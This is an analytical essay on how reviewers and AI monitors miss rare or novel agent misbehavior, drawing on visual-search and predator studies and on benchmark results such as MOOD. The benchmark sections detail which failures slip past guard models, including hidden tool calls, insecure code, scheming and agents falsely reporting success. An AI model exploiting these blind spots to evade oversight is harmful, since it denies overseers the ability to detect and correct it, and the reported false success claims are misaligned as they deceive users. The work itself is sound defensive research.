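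Motivation can also help. In Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent's *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), higher rewards for finding rare targets reduced the prevalence effect, though prevalence still mattered more than reward. Kunar and colleagues used false feedback. Volunteers without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. Some were told that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. They then missed fewer cancers than people who were told nothing, but they raised more false alarms, and d' did not change. False feedback about both misses and false alarms increased false alarms without reducing misses. Truthfully stressing the medical importance of the task also reduced misses.

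An employer could instead choose people who are good at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that measures of visual memory, attention, vigilance, introversion and ability to find common targets together explained more than half of the variation in how well the students found rare ones. Students who did well on these measures found more targets without raising more false alarms. A short test in which half the images contained a target was especially informative, which is useful because measuring someone's miss rate at a realistic prevalence takes thousands of images.

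### Reviewing agent transcripts

None of these experiments used agent transcripts. Anthropic's study of permission requests, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands, is closer to monitoring agents. But it did not vary how often dangerous commands appeared, and the testers judged one command at a time instead of reading a full transcript.

Transcript reviewers also seldom see misbehavior at its base rate, because monitors filter what reaches them. The prevalence they see depends on how the company selects and ranks alerts. The table shows this for the running example, with the same monitor and bell-curve assumptions as before.

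| What the reviewer reads | Share that contain misbehavior |
|---|---|
| Transcripts chosen at random | 0.01% |
| All 10,081 alerts | 0.8% |
| The 2,000 highest-scoring alerts | 3% |
| The 500 highest-scoring alerts | 9% |
| Alerts that survive a second check | 13% |
| The 50 highest-scoring alerts | 44% |

A team that reads every alert faces about the same prevalence as the radiologists in the clinic. If the team also missed 30% of real cases, it would find 57 of the 82 that the monitor flags each day. If it missed only 12%, as the radiologists did in the laboratory, it would find 72. Better filtering could therefore save reviewers' time and keep them in the habit of finding real cases. But if reviewers read alerts in order of score, they would reach the least obvious cases after they had come to expect false alarms, because prevalence is high among the first few dozen alerts and only about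 1% between the 500th and the 2,000th.

Reading differs from visual search in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect. A transcript may run to hundreds of steps, and a reviewer can skim it or stop early, much as a screener can overlook part of a bag. Some reviewers start from a summary, as Anthropic's did. If the summary leaves out the step where the agent misbehaved, the reviewer never sees it, and a looser threshold would not help.

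Recognizing misbehavior is also harder than recognizing a letter, because a reviewer has to classify each action in the context of everything before it. In classification tasks, whether rarity makes people flag more or less depends heavily on feedback. Reviewers who get no feedback might become more suspicious as misbehavior gets rarer. But a reviewer who escalates a harmless transcript will probably hear about it, while one who passes a harmful transcript may never find out. This one-sided feedback seems likely to make reviewers more reluctant to escalate, though none of the experiments above tested it.

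Reviewers usually have to look for many kinds of misbehavior. In baggage studies that Donnelly and colleagues review, people who searched for targets of two different colors looked more often at objects of neither color than people who searched for one. A company might reduce this problem by assigning each reviewer only a few kinds of misbehavior, but each transcript would then need more readings.

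Companies could also put known cases of misbehavior into the review queue. Evans and colleagues inserted old scans in their study and suggest that clinics could do the same as a routine audit. In agent monitoring, this method would measure how many real cases reviewers miss, which a log of discovered incidents cannot do. Suppose reviewers read 500 alerts a day in random order, and about four are real. Adding 51 test cases would raise the prevalence of misbehavior in the queue to 10% and increase the reviewers' reading by a tenth.

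Lowering the threshold catches more misbehavior but might also bring many more false alarms, because misbehavior often resembles legitimate work. Filling the queue with test cases of careless deletions would probably make reviewers better at noticing careless deletions, but it might not help them notice disabled logs. Developers can add test cases of disabled logs once they know to look for them, but they can't do the same for a novel failure because they have no examples of it.

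## How predators overlook uncommon forms of prey

In the probe experiments, students who saw extra Ts found more Ts but no more Os. Birds that hunt camouflaged insects show a similar bias. When a prey species comes in several forms, predators that have learned to find the common form eat disproportionately few of the uncommon ones. Suppose one moth in ten is pale and the rest are dark. A bird that ate moths as it came across them would eat one pale moth for every nine dark ones, but a bird with this bias might eat one for every twenty. Clarke named the effect apostatic selection in 1962.

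An uncommon form can have an advantage without looking like anything harmful. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, use damselflies to distinguish this advantage from mimicry. Females of many damselfly species come in two or three color forms, one of which looks like a male. Mating can take hours, so a female may benefit from avoiding some of it. If male-like females escape attention by passing as males, their success depends on their ratio to real males. If males instead learn to recognize the common female form, each form's success depends on how common it is relative to the other female forms, and looking like a male makes no difference.

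The same two ratios matter in monitoring. The mimicry argument depends on the base rate of misbehavior, whereas apostatic selection depends on how common one kind of misbehavior is relative to the others.

### Search images

The usual explanation for apostatic selection is that predators form a search image. *Selective Attention, Priming, and Foraging Behavior* (Kamil and Bond, 2006) traces the idea to Tinbergen, who recorded which insects tits in a pine wood brought to their nestlings. The birds brought fewer rare insects and more common ones than the insects' numbers would predict, and they tended to bring the same kind several times in a row. Tinbergen suggested in 1960 that a bird starts to look for the features of one kind of prey and filters out everything else, which makes it better at finding that kind and worse at finding others.

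A search image raises d', the bird's ability to tell prey from bark, for one form of prey. The bird then finds more of that form without pecking at more bark, but its d' for other forms may fall. A bird that lowers its threshold instead finds more prey of every form and also pecks at more bark.

Tinbergen's records could not show that birds were getting better at seeing particular prey. Great tits in another study hunted mainly in oak leaves early in the season, then in blackthorn, hawthorn and ash, and finally near the ground. A bird that keeps returning to the best feeding place will repeatedly bring home the same prey, even if its ability to see that prey never changes.

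In a better test, Croze trained wild crows to look for painted seashells with food underneath, then scattered 27 shells on a beach each day. The crows found more shells when all were one color than when there were three colors. Croze had expected the crows to take one color in long runs on the three-color days, but they did not. Kamil and Bond think a predator may need several finds in a row before a search image forms.

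That would explain why rarity helps. Suppose a bird finds all forms of a moth equally easily and in random order. If half the moths are dark, the last three it found will all be dark one time in eight. If a form makes up 5% of the moths, the last three will all be of that form one time in 8,000.

In 1979, Pietrewicz and Kamil controlled the order in which blue jays encountered moths by showing them photographs of tree trunks, half of which had a moth. The jays earned food by pecking at moths. When they saw the same species several times in a row, they became better both at finding it and at rejecting photographs without a moth, and a change in how readily they pecked could not have caused both improvements.

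### Blue jays and digital moths

Photographs limited what the researchers could vary, so Bond and Kamil replaced them with small triangular "moths" made of gray pixels, shown on a speckled background on a computer screen. In *Searching image in blue jays* (Bond and Kamil, 1999), six jays searched for three types of moth. Half the displays contained no moth. A jay that pecked a moth got a piece of mealworm, and one that pecked the background had to wait 30 seconds for the next display.

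Detection improved by an average of 19.8% over a run of eight moths of the same type, compared with 4.3% over a mixed series. The jays wrongly pecked about 5% of the empty displays, and runs did not noticeably change that figure. If a run raised detection from 70% to 84%, which is about the average improvement, and false alarms stayed at 5%, d' would rise from about 2.2 to 2.6. A looser threshold could produce the same improvement only if false alarms rose to about 12%, which would be hard to overlook in thousands of displays.

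After each run, the researchers tested the jays on other moths. The jays had become worse at finding a new moth only when it was better camouflaged than the one in the run. One possible reason is that easy finds teach a bird to give up sooner, as some psychologists think people do when targets are rare. The jays did not give up on empty displays any faster after a run, which counts against that explanation. However, Bond and Kamil note that the jays seemed to dislike giving up at all, so the time they took may be a poor measure of how long they were willing to search.

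A search image may be temporary. In *The effect of background cuing on prey detection* (1998), jays improved over a run only with the better-camouflaged of two moths, and the effect disappeared after extended practice. Other researchers found that very experienced pigeons can look for six targets at once with no obvious loss, though the targets were fairly easy to see. Predators that know every form well may therefore have little trouble with the uncommon ones.

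The experiments above fixed how often each moth appeared. *The Evolution of Virtual Ecology* (Kamil and Bond, 2001) describes one in which the numbers depended on the jays' success at finding the moths. It began with 240 moths, 80 of each of three types. Each day, the computer removed every moth that the six jays found and let the others reproduce until there were 240 again. The number of each type settled at a characteristic level and returned to it after the researchers cut the most common type and added more of another. The more common a type became, the more likely the jays were to find it.

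The researchers then added new types in small numbers. One multiplied until the jays learned to look for it, then declined to about the level of two of the original types. Another was so well camouflaged that only two of the six jays had learned to find it after fifty generations. It soon made up most of the population and would have eliminated the other types if the researchers had not kept replenishing them.

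That last type had the advantage of being rare at first, but it kept escaping detection even after it became the most common moth on the screen. Most of the jays had never learned what to look for, and being shown more of these moths did not teach them, because a jay gets no signal when it overlooks one.

In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, Bond and Kamil (2002) gave 200 virtual moths digital chromosomes that determined their wing patterns, so each moth could look slightly different. Four jays hunted the moths over 100 generations. A moth that the jays overlooked was 2.5 times as likely to reproduce as the average moth they found. The researchers repeated the experiment three times from the same starting population.

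| Camouflage of the moth | Share that jays found | Did jays miss more moths that looked unlike the last one they found? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 92% | No |
| Medium | 89% | No |
| Good | 76% | Yes |

The last column compares each moth only with the last one the jay found, so it does not measure rarity directly. But a moth of an uncommon form will usually look different from the last one found, because it looks different from most moths. The variety of wing patterns also nearly doubled. In all three populations, it ended higher than in simulated populations where moths benefited from being well camouflaged but not from being uncommon. Only four jays took part, and two of them were consistently better than the others at finding moths.

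### Cuckoos in two colors

Like reef fish and monitors, small birds that defend their nests against cuckoos are looking for something harmful. A common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the cuckoo chick throws out the owner's eggs and young. Reed warblers try to prevent this by mobbing adult cuckoos (attacking them to drive them off). Most female cuckoos in Britain are gray and resemble the sparrowhawk, which eats warblers. A few are rufous, a bright reddish brown.

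Reed warblers learn whom to mob partly by watching their neighbors. Davies and Welbergen found in *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism* that warblers mobbed cuckoos more after seeing neighbors do so, but did not become more aggressive toward harmless parrots. In 2012, Thorogood and Davies tested whether this learning was specific to a cuckoo's color. They placed model cuckoos in one of two colors at neighboring nests, then recorded how warblers that had watched the mobbing responded at their own nests to both colors and to a model sparrowhawk. According to the University of Cambridge, the warblers increased their mobbing only of the color their neighbors had mobbed. Local warblers should therefore become alert to one color as it becomes common, but can miss the other.

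Warblers also seem to adjust their overall level of defense. Thorogood and Davies (2013) report in *Reed warbler hosts fine-tune their defenses to track three decades of cuckoo decline* that cuckoos laid in 24% of the reed warbler nests at one English site in 1985 but only 1% in 2012. Over that period, the warblers became less likely to mob cuckoos and to reject foreign eggs. This is consistent with warblers requiring stronger evidence of a threat as cuckoos became rarer. The same species can thus become less suspicious in general while learning to be more suspicious of one color.

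It is less certain whether this learning gives rare cuckoos an advantage. In a commentary quoted by 10,000 Birds, Mappes and Lindström pointed out that rufous cuckoos had not increased in Britain, despite being rare there. They suggested that rufous females might be worse at imitating a predator or have some other disadvantage.

In *Host nest defence does not act as selective agent against plumage polymorphism*, Honza, Štětková and colleagues (2024) looked for the advantage in the wild by filming real cuckoos at the nests of great reed warblers, a related species. Gray and rufous cuckoos did not differ significantly in how often they reached the nest. When the warblers were present, they were about equally likely to attack either color, and rufous cuckoos did not escape notice more often than gray ones. The researchers conclude that nest defense does not explain why cuckoos come in two colors,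 and suggest looking at other stages of the cuckoo's life.

The two results are compatible because Thorogood and Davies measured what reed warblers learn about model cuckoos, while Honza and colleagues measured what happens when live cuckoos visit a different host, the great reed warbler. Great reed warblers are also unusually aggressive. In *Color plumage polymorphism and predator mimicry in brood parasites*, Trnka and Grim (2013) showed them stuffed birds and found that a cuckoo's resemblance to a predator gave it little protection. A host that attacks nearly anything shaped like a cuckoo gains little from learning its color. The cuckoo studies are good evidence that defenders can learn to recognize one form of an enemy without learning to recognize another, but they do not show that the rarer form lays more eggs.

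### When rarity exposes prey

An uncommon form can also be easier to find. Bond gave pigeons trays of mixed beans and wheat. When the grains lay on gravel that hid them, the pigeons took a disproportionate amount of the common grain. On a plain gray background, they took a disproportionate amount of the rare one instead. The pigeons were familiar with both grains, so the difference came from how easily they could see the grains.

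Crowding can have a similar effect. In several experiments where researchers scattered small colored pastries, wild birds ate disproportionately many of the common color. But *Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders* notes that in other experiments birds switched to taking more of the rare form when the prey were dense. A predator facing a crowd has to pick out one animal and keep track of it while the others move around, and an animal that looks different from its neighbors is easier to follow. Biologists call this the oddity effect. Rutz reported in 2012 that goshawks with a stronger preference for odd prey had higher fitness.

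Many predators, however, are wary of food they do not recognize. This wariness protects an uncommon form differently than a search image does, because the predator notices the prey but decides not to eat it. In simulations, adding wariness substantially increased the number of prey forms that evolved, even when predators did not tend to concentrate on common ones.

Looking different is more dangerous for prey with warning colors, because predators learn to avoid the usual pattern and an individual without it may lose its protection. *Predator selection on phenotypic variability of cryptic and aposematic moths* analyzed 2,800 wing images from 82 species and found that wing patterns vary more within camouflaged species than within species with warning colors. This is consistent with rarity helping camouflaged moths and harming those with warning colors, but a comparison between species cannot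 show that predators caused the difference.

Rarity therefore tends to protect prey when they are hard to see, when predators meet them one at a time, and when finding them requires knowing what they look like. It tends to put prey at greater risk when predators can see them easily and choose targets because they look different. Both situations occur in agent transcripts. A command that disables a log may be one line among hundreds of routine commands, and a monitor may miss it unless it has learned that the line matters. The notes that Mythos Preview wrote to "the reviewer" were more like the easily seen prey, since they had nothing to do with the task.

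A bird that is wary of an unfamiliar insect leaves it alone, which saves the insect. Treating unfamiliar behavior as suspicious has the opposite effect in monitoring, because the monitor flags the behavior and exposes the agent.

### Two predictions for trained detectors

To see what these effects would mean for a monitor, consider a simple model in which careless deletions raise one measurable sign of trouble two standard deviations above its average in benign transcripts, and disabled logs raise a different sign by the same amount. The signs vary independently and follow bell curves. Every detector has a threshold that flags 1% of benign transcripts.

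| What the detector does | Share of deletions caught | Share of disabled logs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the sign of deletions | 37% | 1% |
| Adds the two signs together | 18% | 18% |
| Checks each sign separately | 29% | 29% |
| Measures distance from normal across the two signs | 20% | 20% |
| Measures distance from normal across twenty signs | 5% | 5% |

A detector that has learned only the sign of deletions is like a jay with a search image for one kind of prey. Its sensitivity (d') to disabled logs is zero, so it catches them no more often than it flags benign transcripts. Lowering its threshold would not help much, because it would have to flag 29% of benign transcripts to catch 29% of disabled logs. A detector that checks separately for signs of deletions and disabled logs catches the same 29% while flagging only 1% of benign transcripts, but its recall on deletions is eight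 percentage points lower.

The first prediction is that a detector that learns from past failures should miss a larger share of uncommon kinds than of common ones at the same false alarm rate. It should miss nearly all novel kinds that share no signs with the failures it learned from. The effect should be weaker where signs overlap. For example, if disabling a log also raised the deletion sign by one standard deviation, the detector in the first row would catch 9% of disabled logs instead of 1%.

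A jay's search image may fade within minutes, but a guard model keeps what it learned in training and normally judges each transcript separately. Seeing many deletions in the morning should therefore not make it worse at noticing a disabled log that afternoon. A guard model that misses rare misbehavior is more like the jays that never learned to find the best-camouflaged moth than the jays that briefly concentrated on another type.

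The second prediction is that an anomaly detector should catch uncommon and novel kinds of failure about as often as common ones, if they look equally unusual. But the detector has to allow for harmless variation in everything it measures. In the model, its recall falls from 20% to 5% when it measures eighteen more signs that are unrelated to either failure. If a failure looks like ordinary work on every sign, the detector flags it only 1% of the time.

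## How AI monitors perform on kinds of failure they were not trained on

A guard model is likely to miss failures that share no signs with its training examples, while an anomaly detector is likely to catch new failures about as often as known ones if both look equally unusual. Researchers can test these predictions only with failures that were definitely not used to develop the monitor.

### Making sure a failure is new

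Companies train guard models on huge collections of unsafe conversations, and outsiders seldom know what is in them. Researchers could look for a new kind of failure to test, but developers would probably add it to the next model's training data, which would soon make the test useless. Feng and colleagues avoided both problems by training their own guard models on data that left out seven well-known kinds of failure. They call their benchmark MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

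The training set contains about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers took users' messages from a public dataset, had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had a second model score how harmful each answer was. The familiar failures are therefore harmful answers to ordinary chat messages. To check that the other seven kinds were absent, the researchers had a language model search samples of the training set for them. It reported matches for six kinds in under 3% of the guard model's training conversations, and for the seventh kind, controlling replies, in 7.8%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the searching model.

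They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The table gives the results for a guard model built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model.

| Kind of failure | What the assistant does | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | Gives a harmful answer like those in the training data | 90.8% |
| Controlling replies | Subtly steers users toward choices that hurt them | 82.7% |
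| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters users lavishly instead of telling them the truth | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Plans to harm the user and to avoid detection | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool calls | Uses a tool for its own purposes, such as emailing out a user's data, and does not mention it | 2.8% |
| Missing tools | Invents a tool, or claims that a failed call worked | 0.6% |
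| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% |

Average recall on the seven held-out kinds is 31%. The paper's own average, 38.8%, is higher because it includes the familiar failures.

Under the bell-curve assumption, d' is about 3.7 for familiar failures and 0.4 for hidden tool calls. It is slightly below zero for missing tools, because the guard model flagged a smaller share of these lies than of ordinary safe conversations.

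The pattern fits the prediction that recall depends on shared signs. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest guard model and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line, with safe ones toward one end and unsafe ones toward the other. Controlling and sycophantic replies fell along the same line, so the guard model could classify them the way it classified familiar conversations. Conversations with tool calls or insecure code lay far from the line. Controlling replies also had the most suspected matches in the training data, so they may have been less new than the other kinds.

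The near-zero figures show that the single threshold Feng and colleagues used for all traffic fails, but they don't prove that the guard model can't distinguish insecure code from secure code. The 1% false alarm rate comes from ordinary chats, and MOOD has no matching set of honest conversations about code or tools. If the guard model gives a very low score to everything that contains code, it might still score insecure code higher than secure code, and a separate threshold for coding work might catch some of it.

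### How overall recall hides the problem

Suppose the monitor in the running example has a recall of 90.8% on the day's 90 familiar cases and 2.8% on the 10 novel ones, the same recall as for hidden tool calls. It would catch about 82 familiar cases a day and one novel case every three or four days. Its overall recall would be 82%, even though it misses nearly all the novel cases.

Overall recall barely depends on how the monitor handles novel failures, because there are so few of them.

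| Recall on novel cases | Overall recall | Novel cases missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 10 |
| 2.8% | 82% | 9.7 |
| 31% | 85% | 6.9 |
| 90.8% | 91% | 0.9 |

Novel cases make up a tenth of the misbehavior in this example but more than half of what the monitor misses. A company that tested the monitor on its log of past incidents might not even see the drop in recall from 91% to 82%, because the log would contain no novel cases.

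The company would eventually notice if a novel failure became common. If agents misbehaved 90 times a day in the novel way and 10 times in the familiar way, overall recall would fall to about 12%, even though the monitor and its threshold had not changed.

### How anomaly detectors score a conversation

Feng and colleagues tried to catch more of the held-out failures by adding anomaly detectors. Their perplexity detector is a language model that they trained to predict the text of safe conversations. It reads a new conversation one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives each token a probability based on everything before it. If the conversation has n tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_n, then on the usual definition

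perplexity = exp(−(log p_1 + … + log p_n) / n)

A conversation has a perplexity of 4 if every token has a probability of 1/4, and 10 if every token has a probability of 1/10. Unusual text gets lower probabilities and therefore has higher perplexity.

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a conversation, so a short anomaly in a long conversation hardly changes it. If 300 tokens each have a probability of 1/4, perplexity is 4. If ten of them instead have a probability of 1/1,000, it rises only to 4.8. Feng and colleagues found this problem in their data. Flattery makes many tokens in a reply improbable, but in a conversation about a failed tool call, only a few tokens are.

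The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard model's activations instead of the text. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each safe training conversation, then calculated their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction and how they vary together. For a new conversation with activations x, the score is

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

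If the directions vary independently, this means measuring the distance in each direction in standard deviations, squaring those distances, adding them up and taking the square root. Suppose safe conversations have a standard deviation of 10 units in one direction and 1 unit in another. A conversation 10 units from the average scores 1 if the difference is entirely in the first direction and 10 if it is entirely in the second.

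Feng and colleagues found that the combined monitor's average recall on held-out failures depended on which model supplied the activations. Recall was 38% with activations from the trained guard model and 32% with activations from the original Gemma model, barely above the guard model's own 31%.

To combine a guard model with a detector, they added the two scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score

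The weight λ must put the scores on a comparable scale, since Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100 and guard scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar failures, and never used the held-out kinds to tune it. A company could do the same, because choosing λ this way requires no examples of the failures the company hopes to catch.

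### What the detectors added

The last column of this table gives the share of the harmless Swahili conversations that each monitor flagged.

| Monitor | Average recall on the seven held-out kinds | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 31% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 36% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 38% | 98.4% |
| With both | 39% | 97.8% |

The two detectors together raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. This average, like the paper's, includes the familiar failures. The detectors helped most with failures that the guard model already caught some of the time. Recall rose from 46% to 70% on jailbreaks and from 37% to 51% on scheming. But the combined monitor still caught only 2.2% of hidden tool calls, 0.7% of missing tools and 0.6% of insecure code. The Mahalanobis detector did somewhat better on these three without the perplexity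 detector, reaching 8.5% on hidden tool calls.

An anomaly detector can't catch a failure that looks ordinary, such as an agent's routine confirmation of a booking it never made. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model that its developers keep updating from real traffic. The paper raises a related problem with an earlier system, which adapts only when an anomaly alarm goes off. Harmful content that resembles ordinary traffic may never set off the alarm, in which case the system doesn't learn from it.

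Loosening the guard model's threshold also produces about the same gain as using both detectors. When Feng and colleagues let the guard model flag 2% of safe conversations instead of 1%, the average that includes familiar failures rose from 38.8% to 44.1%, compared with 45.7% for both detectors. In the running example, doubling the false alarm rate would add 10,000 false alarms a day.

Detectors can add false alarms of their own, as the Swahili conversations show. If 1% of the example's benign transcripts, or about 10,000 a day, were in a language missing from its training data, the Mahalanobis detector would flag about 9,800 of them. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to that data, the detector flagged 7.6% of the Swahili test set, with no loss of average recall. At that rate, the extra false alarms in the example would fall to about 760 a day.

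This fix takes little work, but someone has to repeat it for each harmless change, such as a new programming language, customer or tool. It may also make harmful conversations in Swahili harder to detect, because they too look less unusual once Swahili counts as normal. The benchmark did not measure this effect. The perplexity detector seems the better choice where harmless changes are common, since it provided more than half of the gain in recall and flagged far fewer of the Swahili conversations.

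### Larger models, ensembles and more varied training

Larger guard models did better on average. The table gives average recall on the seven held-out kinds of failure for two families of open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Model | Parameters | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 21% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 31% | 39% |
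| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 24% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 28% | 37% |

The smallest Qwen model with both detectors slightly outperformed a guard model about 20 times its size. The detectors barely helped the largest Gemma model, perhaps because Feng and colleagues used training settings that did not suit it, having kept them the same for every size. Size made no difference to the worst failures. None of the six guard models caught a measurable share of insecure code, and none caught more than about 3% of hidden tool calls or 1% of missing tools.

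An ensemble did not help either. Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and used the highest of their scores, hoping that at least one model would flag an unfamiliar conversation. Average recall on held-out kinds of failure was 29%, slightly below that of a single guard model. The five models gave very similar scores, so they mostly missed the same failures.

Training on more varied data helped more. For each held-out kind of failure, the researchers trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six kinds. These results are for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

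| Held-out kind | Original training data | Other six kinds added |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling replies | 83% | 89% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 50% | 58% |
| Jailbreaks | 46% | 61% |
| Scheming | 37% | 82% |
| Hidden tool calls | 3% | 41% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 31% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 2% |
| Average | 31% | 52% |

The average gain of about 20 percentage points is well over twice the gain from both anomaly detectors. Some of this gain comes from similarity between the kinds of failure. Adding hidden tool calls alone had already raised recall on missing tools to 28%, probably because both failures involve deception about tools.

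To test whether variety itself helped, Feng and colleagues also trained separate guard models, each on one extra kind of failure, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. The model with varied training clearly beat this pool only on scheming and hidden tool calls. They conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone. However, the comparison slightly disadvantages the single model, because each of the six guard models in the pool could flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could have flagged up to 6%.

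Still, training a monitor on more kinds of failure does not reliably help it catch new ones. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model caught only 0.5% of hidden tool calls after training on all six other kinds of failure, including missing tools.

### Do large general-purpose models do better?

The obvious objection to MOOD is that many of companies' best monitors are large general-purpose models that follow written instructions, rather than small, narrowly trained guard models. The large models' general training included text about insecure code, fraud, sabotage and lying, so few failures would be entirely new to them.

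One result in MOOD slightly supports this objection. Feng and colleagues trained some models only to follow instructions, with no specialized safety examples, and asked them to rate conversations against written principles. The 9-billion-parameter version caught 15% of hidden tool calls, five times as many as the guard model, but it did much worse on most other kinds of failure. Five of the six models caught nothing at all, probably because they gave their worst rating to more than 1% of safe conversations, which left no usable threshold.

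In AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues tested 22 general-purpose models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair contains a misbehaving response and a benign response to the same task. The misbehavior falls into three categories. The first, safety and permission violations, includes harmful answers and insecure code. In the second, sycophancy and bias, a hint in the prompt leads a model to a wrong answer, and the researchers kept only cases in which the same model had answered correctly without the hint. In the third, specification gaming, a model exploits a loophole to look successful without doing the task, and two experts had to agree that it had done so.

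Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and the monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Safety violations were the easiest category to catch. The monitors often missed sycophancy and seldom raised false alarms over it, which suggests that they detected few signs of a problem whether or not a response was sycophantic. Asking the monitors to quote evidence helped with safety violations but also led to many more false alarms. It did little for sycophancy, which the researchers think is because a hint's influence is spread through the reasoning, so there may be no single sentence to quote.

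General-purpose models therefore also catch some kinds of failure much more readily than others, even without training on this benchmark's categories. The test used relatively cheap models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Companies had much stronger models by late 2026, so a current monitor's miss rates are probably lower.

Yang and colleagues trained a small general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to be a better monitor. Training on safety violations in code reduced its miss rate on new examples of them from 59% to zero, with false alarms on only 3% of benign responses. But the trained model missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on the researchers' full collection of about 154,000 examples raised the miss rate on unseen specification gaming from 49% to 70%. Specialized training can thus make a monitor miss failures that it previously caught. Part of the rise may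 come from a stricter threshold for flagging responses, because the same training also made the model raise fewer false alarms overall. The yes-or-no verdicts make it hard to distinguish a stricter threshold from a weaker ability to detect failures.

*VerifyMAS* (2026), which studies how to trace failures in teams of agents, reports a similar setback. After a model was trained on ten types of failure, it did worse on some measures than it had before training when tested on four unseen types. The model generalized better when it was trained instead to check whether the evidence supported a stated hypothesis, such as a description of one type of error. Developers can then add a new type of error by describing it, but someone has to think of that type first.

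### Agents that falsely report success

General-purpose models also struggle with a failure that they can certainly describe. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone through, but the database contains no such refund. Agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of 9,876 simulated customer-service runs and falsely reported success in at least 616 of those failures.

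Five language models, given several sets of instructions, judged whether agents had completed their tasks. The best achieved an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best judge did no better when given the full specification of the correct result. The judges tended to believe agents' confident closing messages, whatever had happened. In a second set of tests, the agents wrote no closing message and the judges saw only the agents' software commands. The judges did no better, even when told that commands that only read data could not complete a task that required changing it.

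A simple detector did much better than the judges. It learned from labelled runs which words and word pairs tended to accompany false success, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. Advani reports that when each system flagged 10% of runs, the detector caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught only 13%.

That comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test set but only 7% of the detector's. When nearly half of all runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC allows a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the base rate. If 7% of runs are false successes and 10% of runs are flagged, then under the bell-curve assumption the judge's AUROC corresponds to catching about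 21% of false successes and the detector's to about 46%, so the detector still does better, but only by a factor of about two.

The detector also performed worse in settings it was not trained on. When it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.69, not far above that of the best judge. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new setting, its AUROC recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. The detector depends on the vocabulary of the setting it was trained on. The judges can handle the vocabulary of both settings, but they base their verdicts on the wrong evidence. They were models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may make this mistake less often.

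### How instructions narrow what a monitor looks for

A prompted monitor also detects fewer kinds of misbehavior than its general knowledge would suggest if its instructions describe only one threat. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tested Google's Gemma 4 with different instructions on two kinds of attack. In one, a user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. In the other, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email.

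| What the instructions ask the monitor to judge | AUROC on split-up requests | AUROC on hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The intent behind the tasks as a whole | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| The agent's current action | 0.95 | 0.985 |

When its prompt was written to catch split-up requests, the monitor did little better than guessing at detecting hidden instructions. The model could evidently recognize both attacks, so lack of knowledge was not the problem. The prompt worked rather like a search image, the mental picture a predator uses to find familiar prey, except that a developer can replace a prompt in minutes. Asking the monitor about the agent's actions also requires less foresight than describing each threat, because every threat can only affect the world through some action.

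The researchers also made versions of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Even when told to judge actions, monitors on most models still flagged between 28% and 48% of these, which suggests that they were reacting partly to how dangerous the conversation sounded.

A general-purpose model may also flag a new failure but give it the wrong label. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from several lists of risks, then asked models whether unsafe content belonged to one of the remaining categories. Models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini tended to assign it to one even when none fit. A later filter that keeps only certain categories may discard a mislabelled flag, much as Anthropic thinks happened to the flags on Mythos Preview's accidental deletions.

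### Is the failure new, or just subtle?

The false reports of success were hard to catch because they sounded convincing, not because lying was a new kind of failure for the judges. A novel failure can also be subtle, so when a monitor has low recall on one, it is hard to tell whether the novelty or the subtlety is responsible.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, isolated the effect of subtlety by varying only how blunt the requests were. Karne had a language model rewrite 647 harmful requests so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. Two other models checked that the intent had not changed, and people checked a sample. Karne set each guard model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless requests.

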